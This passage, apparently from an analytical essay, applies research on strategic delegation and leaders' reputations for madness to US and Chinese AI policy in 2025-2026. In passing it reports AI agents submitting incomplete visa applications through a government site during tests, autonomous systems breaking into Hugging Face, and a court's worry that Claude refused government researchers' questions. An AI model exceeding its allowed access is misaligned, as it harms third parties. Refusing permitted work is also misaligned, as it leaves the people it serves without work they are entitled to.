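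McManus first asked whether a leader's reputation for madness deters other states from starting a militarised dispute, meaning a threat, display or use of force. Her data contain 62,384 observations, each pairing a possible attacker with a possible target in a given year. The attacker started a dispute in about 0.7 per cent of them. Her estimates imply that a risk of 0.7 per cent rises to about 1.1 per cent when the target's leader has a slight reputation for madness and to about 6 per cent when he has a strong one.

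The finding for strong reputations holds when McManus compares only leaders in similar circumstances, averages reputations over ten years, or includes pairs of states that have little to do with each other. But the estimated effect shrinks by about two fifths when she looks only at pairs with a dispute in the previous 15 years, so part of the original difference may come from comparing hostile pairs of states with peaceful ones.

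She then examined 759 disputes that had already begun, and found that the target responded with military action in 42 per cent of them. A strong reputation for madness in the leader who started the dispute raises the chance of a military response from 42 per cent to about 59 per cent. A slight reputation appears to lower it to about 35 per cent, but that difference is not statistically significant.

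This evidence is much weaker than the evidence on deterrence. Leaders with a strong reputation started only about 14 of the disputes. The effect disappears when McManus averages reputations over five or ten years. It also disappears when she keeps only disputes started by a state that wanted to change the status quo, although those are the cases where a leader is most clearly trying to extract something.

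The effect also depends on military power. The next table applies the corrected estimates to a dispute in which the target would respond 42 per cent of the time to a leader with no reputation for madness.

| Reputation of the leader who started the dispute | His state has 30% of the two states' military power | His state has 80% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 42% |
| Slight | 18% | 39% |
| Strong | 43% | 68% |

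A slight reputation for madness helps a leader whose state is the weaker of the two, and the effect is significant when that state has less than about 40 per cent of their combined power. A strong reputation does more harm the more powerful the leader's state is. McManus concludes that the madman theory mainly benefits militarily weak leaders who seem only slightly mad.

### When concessions do not buy peace

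She gives the explanation reported by CEIBS, that people believe a mad leader's threats but not his promises of peace. An example with invented numbers shows why a little madness might help but a lot might not. Suppose a rival loses 4 by giving in to a demand and 10 in a war, and may be attacked even after giving in.

| Leader | Chance of war if the rival refuses | Chance of war if it gives in | Expected loss from refusing | Expected loss from giving in |
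|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 30% | 5% | 3 | 4.5 |
| Slightly mad | 70% | 10% | 7 | 5 |
| Very mad | 95% | 65% | 9.5 | 10.5 |

The rival gives in only to the slightly mad leader. It is certain that the very mad leader will attack if it refuses, but giving in reduces the chance of war by only 30 percentage points, so it gains 3 and loses 4. The leader's influence depends on how much giving in reduces the chance of war, which here must be more than 40 points. A powerful state can attack more easily after receiving a concession, so this could also explain why madness does more harm to powerful states in a dispute.

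The results on deterrence do not fit this explanation. If the main problem were the rival's fear of a later attack, a reputation for madness should do the most harm when the leader's state is strong. In the corrected tables, it does more harm when his state is weak, although this pattern is statistically significant only for slight reputations for madness. States may find it safer to threaten a weak leader whom everyone already dislikes. McManus accepts that support for her explanation is mixed and suggests that distrust matters more once two states are in conflict.

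McManus's results on disputes matter for a bold delegate in an AI race mainly if his state wants a concession in exchange for slowing down. Her results on deterrence are more relevant to the risk of sabotage, since they suggest that a leader others regard as dangerous may attract attacks.

### Mad, resolute or tolerant of risk

A bold delegate may not seem mad, and journalists might call a leader mad only because he is cruel or hostile to their own country. McManus tried to remove some of this noise by leaving out quotations or by using only sources from outside the United States. Neither change made much difference to the deterrence result for strong reputations. In the analysis of disputes, however, leaving out quotations halved the estimated effect of a strong reputation, which was then no longer statistically significant.

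She also compared reputations for madness with reputations for resolve. A reputation for resolve is closer to what a bold delegate needs, because his rival must believe that he will not back down. It had no clear effect on whether other states started disputes with a leader. Targets seemed more likely to respond with force when the leader who started the dispute had a strong reputation for resolve, though the estimate barely reaches the weakest conventional level of significance. The data therefore give little support to the idea that a reputation for resolve makes a rival yield, at least in military disputes.

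### Why the appointment itself is a problem for the evidence

States may choose bold leaders because they already face hostile rivals, so even a strong correlation between the two would not show that boldness provokes hostility. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all states face a hostile rival and half face a friendly one. A hostile rival attacks a cautious leader 20 per cent of the time, and a friendly rival 2 per cent. A bold leader halves either risk. If 80 per cent of states with a hostile rival choose a bold leader, and 20 per cent of those with a friendly rival do, then bold leaders are attacked 8.2 per cent of the time and cautious leaders 5.6 per cent, even though boldness reduces the risk of attack.

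Rivals then attack 8.2 per cent of the states with bold leaders and 5.6 per cent of those with cautious leaders. A researcher who compared the two groups would conclude that boldness invites attack, although in this example it prevents half of the attacks. Researchers can also overestimate the benefit of boldness. If governments appoint bold officials mainly when they have a large lead and expect the rival to give way, the officials will appear to have caused a retreat that would have happened without them.

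McManus reduces the problem by controlling for military power, democracy, distance and recent disputes, and by measuring each reputation a year before the outcome. She cannot control for dangers that governments saw but her data do not record. A crisis can also last more than a year. If a leader's threats lead journalists to call him mad one year and lead another state to confront him the next, the reputation will seem to have caused the confrontation.

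A few leaders also strongly influence the results. Saddam Hussein appears in 12 of the 20 observations that most affect the estimates on deterrence, many of them from the years around the 1991 Gulf War. The American-led coalition would presumably have fought him over his invasion of Kuwait even if newspapers had portrayed him as sane.

Saddam Hussein's case also shows how much these data differ from strategic delegation. Nobody more cautious appointed him to frighten other states, and nobody could have recalled him if it had not worked. The same is true of Kim Il-Sung, who is also among the influential observations. In the theory, a principal compares several candidates and picks one who is only as bold as it needs. The leaders with the strongest reputations for madness are probably bolder than any principal would have chosen, so their failures do not show that a moderately bold delegate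 would fail.

The company data are closer to the theory in this respect, because owners or their boards set managers' incentives and can adjust them when they prove too strong. Bloomfield also had a date on which contracts became public for reasons largely unrelated to any one firm's rivals. A comparable study of governments would need appointments that depended partly on luck, such as those that follow a very close election or a minister's sudden death. A researcher could then compare how rivals treated states that got a bold official by chance and states that narrowly missed getting one.

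## Cases from AI policy in the United States and China, 2025–2026

None of the recent appointments in AI policy was made at random, so researchers cannot use them for a clean comparison. We can still ask of each case whether the delegate was less risk-averse than the principal, whether the rival could see this, whether the appointment was hard to undo, and how the rival responded. The government's stated reasons and explanations from domestic politics also matter.

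### David Sacks as adviser

In December 2024, President-elect Donald Trump announced that David Sacks, a Silicon Valley investor, would be his "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency. His job was to advise the administration on AI policy, according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*. He sounds like a bold delegate. When CBS News asked him about fears that AI could harm people, he replied, "I think this is becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026).

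But Trump sounds similar to Sacks. KUNR reports that he has largely dismissed warnings about AI, and Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026) reports that he has resisted tighter regulation. Nothing either man has said in public suggests that Sacks gives catastrophe less weight than Trump does. If their views match, θ is about 1, and a rival that already knew Trump's opinion learned little from the appointment.

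One could instead treat the American public as the principal and the president as its bold delegate. Khaleej Times describes lawmakers under growing pressure from voters who want to curb or slow AI, mainly because they fear for their jobs and for society. His election would be strategic delegation only if voters had chosen him partly for his effect on foreign AI programmes, which seems unlikely.

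Sacks was responsible for cryptocurrency as well as AI, which suggests a domestic explanation for his appointment, since his views on cryptocurrency could hardly make China train its AI systems more slowly. Khaleej Times notes that crypto entrepreneurs have become major backers of Trump. This evidence is only circumstantial, but domestic politics explains the choice of a technology investor at least as well as a plan to influence Beijing would.

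Sacks's appointment and its time limit were both public. Fortune (2024) reported that he would be a special government employee, who can serve at most 130 days a year. On 26 March 2026 he said that he had reached that limit and was stepping down. He had been able to stay for more than a year because, as Bose explained for Reuters, the cap applies to days worked in a 12-month period rather than to the length of the appointment. A foreign government could have known from the start that his time was limited, that an adviser makes no decisions himself, and that the president can ignore him.

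Sacks's departure changed little either. He became co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a committee of experts from industry and universities, and still advises Trump on AI. A rival that had held out for a more cautious replacement would have gained little by waiting.

Bose reports that Sacks presided over a loosening of the Biden administration's restrictions on shipping AI chips to China. A government that had appointed a bold delegate to make China slow its AI development would have had little reason to loosen those restrictions.

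Looser chip rules would also hide any effect of the appointment. In the earlier race, each state slows down when the other speeds up. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that state B gains access to better chips, which cut its expense at any given speed to a quarter. B then speeds up from 4 to 8 if state A has no delegate, but only to 4.4 if A has a bold delegate with a θ of 0.5. An observer who saw B move from 4 to 4.4 after the appointment might conclude that the delegate's boldness had made B faster, although B would have reached 8 without the appointment. Even perfect figures on the pace of Chinese AI since January 2025 could not, on their own, show how China responded to Sacks.

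### Sacks and the slowdown

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called on companies to slow down. Sam Altman, who runs its competitor OpenAI, agreed. Sacks answered on social media, "People may be surprised by my response: go ahead."

KUNR describes this as support for a slowdown. *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026), an account of Sacks's Bloomberg interview from the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, describes him as opposed to an industry-wide slowdown. The two accounts are compatible, because Sacks told OpenAI and Anthropic that they could each slow down on their own if their unreleased models were dangerous enough to justify it. He rejected Amodei's proposal that the government exempt the companies from antitrust law so that they could discuss coordinating a slower pace. He said that safety was their basic duty and that they should not use it to bargain for exemptions.

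Sacks also doubted the companies' motives. In posts quoted in The Tribune's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action*, he said that if they demanded regulation but would not slow down voluntarily, people would conclude that they wanted rules that protected their own position, or wanted to influence an election. He also told them that they faced huge liability if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack.

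Sacks wanted to delegate decisions about pace to the companies and let the courts and the market discipline them, so he had not become a cautious delegate. According to 凤凰网, he agreed with Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, that AI companies should be liable for their models and might face civil or even criminal cases over unsafe ones. He was also open to transparency rules and audits if the auditors were truly independent of the companies.

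Liability makes a company count harm to other people as a loss of its own, so it has much the same effect as a higher θ. Liability works best for moderate harms. A company worth 10 that might cause a harm of 100 can lose no more than 10, so even with perfect courts it would count only a tenth of the harm. Liability could therefore make OpenAI much more careful about cyberattacks but still leave it willing to risk disasters whose damages would be many times what the company is worth.

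### Jay Clayton and the Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 Trump chose Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI.) Trump said the force would coordinate the federal government's efforts, keep America in the lead and protect the interests of all Americans. The other members named in Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office.

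"The risk of not being first is high," Clayton told the Wall Street Journal. In an earlier television interview, he had rejected a pause, saying that other countries were continuing to develop the technology.

These bold remarks don't show that Clayton thinks a catastrophe is unlikely. He also said that coming second would increase the risks, "particularly from our adversaries", and that being first would help the United States deal with them. An official who feared AI more than the president did could say the same, as long as he trusted American systems more than Chinese ones. Tan calls this motive the saviour premium. Beijing could therefore badly misjudge Clayton if it took his wish to be first as a sign that he was relaxed about the danger.

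The remarks also show no difference between Clayton and Trump. According to Khaleej Times, Clayton said that Trump had insisted on American primacy as a task for the force, so Clayton may have been repeating his instructions.

The domestic reasons for creating the force are easier to find. It followed a voluntary accord in which AI companies promised to review their own work, and a series of incidents that had alarmed officials in Washington. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* (2026) describes Clayton's career in corporate law, financial regulation and criminal prosecution. He has no background in the technology industry. A former prosecutor and regulator seems a more natural choice for reassuring voters and Congress than for unnerving a foreign rival, since a president with that aim could have found a better-known enthusiast for AI.

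Clayton's later statements fit that reading. On 17 October he said Americans want to know that the government is "the cop on the beat". MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that the task force is considering whether to require AI companies to report incidents. Clayton cited a case in which Anthropic's AI agents, which can act on their own, submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a State Department website during tests. He said the government had immediately told Anthropic to help those affected and prevent a recurrence, and that companies are responsible when their products hack websites. He also said he did not want to hold developers back.

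An incident-reporting rule would not necessarily slow anyone down. A foreign government can therefore learn more from Clayton's statements since October about how he would handle accidents than about how fast he would let companies move.

The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), the task force's duties include serving as the department's main point of contact with Clayton's force, acting against the misuse of AI by foreign states and criminals, and advising on rules that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation". This suggests that the administration still wants to lead and regards foreign misuse as a threat to that lead, but it does not commit the government to any particular pace.

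Clayton has little power to bind the government either. His task force has until about 1 February 2027, 120 days in all, to make recommendations to Trump and his chief of staff, who can reject them. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) predicts that the new Democratic majorities, elected in November, will investigate AI companies' conduct over the past two years. A rival that wants to know how long the present policy will last has good reason to wait for the recommendations and the new Congress.

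### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A company that supplies AI to the armed forces can have more control over events than an adviser, because it can forbid some uses of its product. In February 2026 Anthropic's model, Claude, was the only one available on the American military's classified systems. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) describes how the relationship broke down. Administration officials called it unworkable for the military to argue with Anthropic over individual uses of the model, before or after the fact. The use of Claude in the American raid on Nicolás Maduro, the Venezuelan leader, worsened the dispute. The Pentagon claims that an Anthropic executive raised concerns afterwards, which Anthropic denies.

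Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal* that Anthropic wanted guarantees that the military would not use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use the model for "all lawful purposes". On 27 February it labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and within hours OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on the Pentagon's classified network.

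OpenAI disputes that the government replaced a cautious delegate with a bold one. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's* (2026), Altman said that the agreement reflected his company's ban on domestic mass surveillance and its requirement that humans be responsible for the use of force. Tom's Hardware (2026) called the conditions "functionally identical" to Anthropic's, although it understood that the two sides had not yet signed a formal contract. However, Axios had reported earlier that OpenAI, Google and xAI had lifted their ordinary safeguards for the military's unclassified systems. OpenAI may therefore have been more accommodating than Anthropic while holding the same principles.

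The dispute is weak evidence about either company's θ because it was about surveillance and weapons, not about how fast to build AI or how likely it is to escape control. A company could accept every military use and still want to develop AI slowly.

The department's demand also differs from strategic delegation in a more basic way. Schelling's principals hand over a decision so that someone else's preferences will govern it, but when a supplier must allow every lawful use, the government's own preferences prevail. The department wanted to take discretion back from a company, and its stated reason was military reliability. China could observe the dispute as it unfolded, but it could learn more from it about the American government than about OpenAI.

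On 1 May the department went further and cleared eight companies for its classified networks: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX, Reflection and Oracle (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI*, 2026). Martin (2026), in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*, attributed Anthropic's absence to its safety limits on military use.

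This is government support for chosen companies, but it doesn't create a national champion like the one in Brander and Spencer's model, where one firm competes on behalf of the whole country. With eight suppliers, the department can replace any that refuses its terms, so each has less bargaining power than Anthropic had when Claude was the only model available. A single company is therefore less likely to force the government into a pace it did not choose. Companies may also compete to be the most compliant.

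### Can the government change its mind about Anthropic?

The exclusion of Anthropic has been in doubt almost from the beginning. The department formally designated the company a supply chain risk on 3 March under two laws, and Anthropic challenged the designation under both. In August a federal court in California ruled for the company, finding the designation invalid under one of the laws and an unconstitutional retaliation for speaking out, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

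On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the decision under the other law, by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) summarises the evidence that persuaded the majority. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one government agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible military operation would break its terms of use. The majority thought it reasonable to worry that the model might refuse to cooperate during an operation and that people might die as a result. They also held that the law can apply to a supplier that has no bad intentions.

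The two courts disagreed about the government's motive. The California court thought the government was punishing Anthropic for its public statements. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) notes that the majority in Washington thought the department had reacted to the company's refusal to accept a contract term. Neither court described the government as trying to influence China.

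Anthropic then asked all the judges of the Washington court to rehear the case. On 18 November the administration urged them to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the judges will probably agree to rehear it, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The department can also drop the exclusion at any time, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer point out that it kept using a government version of Claude after the decision.

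The dispute is discouraging for any state that hopes to reassure a rival by relying on a cautious company. The rival has now seen a government try to shut out a supplier that insisted on limits. It would have to consider whether a company that refused to race would keep its contracts, which in this dispute depends on a court case that is still pending.

### Companies that want to go slower

OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training in 2026 and called for slower development. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops AI, supported Amodei's idea. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, did not endorse a general slowdown but wrote that alignment could be "the gating factor for scaling" as the company's models approach the frontier.

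The government publicly disagreed with them. 凤凰网 reports that Trump dismissed fears of runaway AI in a string of posts and attacked the push for a slowdown as politically motivated during a phone call that Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, took on stage. Clayton said that no American should think a pause was a good strategy. In this case, the delegates who set the day-to-day pace were more cautious than their principal, the reverse of the assumption in the theory of bold delegates.

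In July, OpenAI's autonomous systems broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Khaleej Times describes the break-in as the start of a run of incidents. The companies may have concluded from this new evidence that AI was more dangerous than they had thought. Sacks offered a less flattering explanation, that after Hugging Face it was "simply good business" to give up some power in exchange for more reliable products. Either motive could lead a company to slow down, though a purely commercial one would probably fade once customers stopped worrying.

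Amodei's request for an antitrust exemption points to a weakness in any voluntary pause. A company that slows down alone may lose customers to domestic competitors, and companies can't easily agree to slow down together if the law treats their talks as collusion. Sacks opposed an exemption, which left each company to slow down alone. A voluntary pause is also easy to end, because a company can resume training without anyone's permission. China could read about the pauses but had no particular reason to expect them to last.

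Cautious companies can hurt or help the United States, depending on how China reacts. Using the same invented numbers as before, suppose a company sets state A's speed and weighs catastrophe one and a half times as heavily as A does. If B speeds up when A slows down, A's payoff falls from 8 to −4.4, even though the expected harm falls by about a quarter. If B slows down when A does, A's payoff rises from −16 to −12.6. Trump's objection to a slowdown makes sense in the first case but is a mistake in the second.

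### What can be seen of China

Companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba build China's leading models. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, vets AI services before companies offer them to the public, and the leaders of the Communist Party can overrule both the regulator and the companies. A bold Chinese company would therefore be a weak commitment device, because the United States would expect Beijing to restrain the company as soon as it suited Beijing to do so.

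Chinese readers can follow American policy closely. The commercial news portal 凤凰网 published its account of Sacks's interview the next morning, together with Trump's posts and Huang's remarks playing down the risks of AI. The report is a factual summary of Bloomberg's and does not comment on what China should do. It shows that the disagreement between American companies and the White House was visible in China, but 凤凰网 does not speak for the Chinese government.

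Official reactions to the American appointments are harder to find. The KUNR and Fortune accounts of Clayton's appointment mention no response from Beijing. This is weak evidence of indifference, because reporters rarely wait for a foreign reaction before covering an announcement, and a government can change its plans without commenting on another country's adviser.

Beijing may not distinguish between companies and the state in the same way Washington does. A Chinese analyst who saw American AI companies as an extension of state power, as the military researchers Patell and Guest mention do, would have struggled to explain why the heads of the leading companies asked for a slower pace in September and the president mocked the idea. The analyst might have concluded that the government had lost control of its companies, or that the talk of slowing down was meant to deceive China, and neither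 conclusion would give China a reason to slow down.

In the same month, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, perhaps to discuss accidents that could harm either country. Talks do not limit how fast either country develops AI, and a state that intends to race has as much reason to attend as one that wants to slow down, if only to learn what the other is doing. Sacks, an American adviser, had warned the companies earlier in September that China was very unlikely to join a global agreement, but this was his prediction and not a statement of Chinese policy.

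### Does either country react to the other's speed?

American officials cite China's progress as a reason not to slow down. Trump argues that a slowdown could give Chinese firms an advantage, and Clayton made a similar argument against a pause. If they mean it, the United States would respond to faster Chinese progress by speeding up, even if a Chinese leader had appointed a bold delegate to frighten Washington into slowing down.

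However, such statements do not show what the United States would do if China slowed down. In the RAND model, each country accelerates regardless of what the other does, and its leaders could sincerely point to the other's progress while intending to race in any case. Clayton's argument about being first would be somewhat weaker if China fell far behind. But Trump has other reasons that do not depend on China. He thinks that the warnings are exaggerated and that federal law enforcement can deal with people who misuse AI.

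The US government's actions are also hard to reconcile with its words. It let more AI chips go to China, which officials would have been reluctant to do if they had regarded every gain in Chinese speed as a danger. Perhaps they thought that the chips would make little difference, or that American sales were worth the risk. Huang, who advises the president on AI, runs a company that makes such chips. The Chinese threat is also a convenient argument against regulation at home, and speakers give up nothing by making it, so the decision on chips deserves more weight than the speeches.

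There is even less sign of a state holding back because its rival is racing. An official would have to argue that a second racer makes the race too dangerous and that his own country should therefore give way. Amodei came closest to asking for restraint, but he proposed that American companies coordinate with each other. Sacks, Clayton and Trump all mentioned China as a complication or a threat, never as a reason for the United States to slow down.

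The evidence on China is inconclusive. Chinese companies could have sped up because of American boldness, because they had better access to chips, or because they wanted customers. The Super Intelligence Force's recommendations may allow a better test. If Trump adopts them and they clearly change the pace of American development while the rules on chip exports stay the same, researchers could check whether Chinese companies train and release models faster or slower over the following months.
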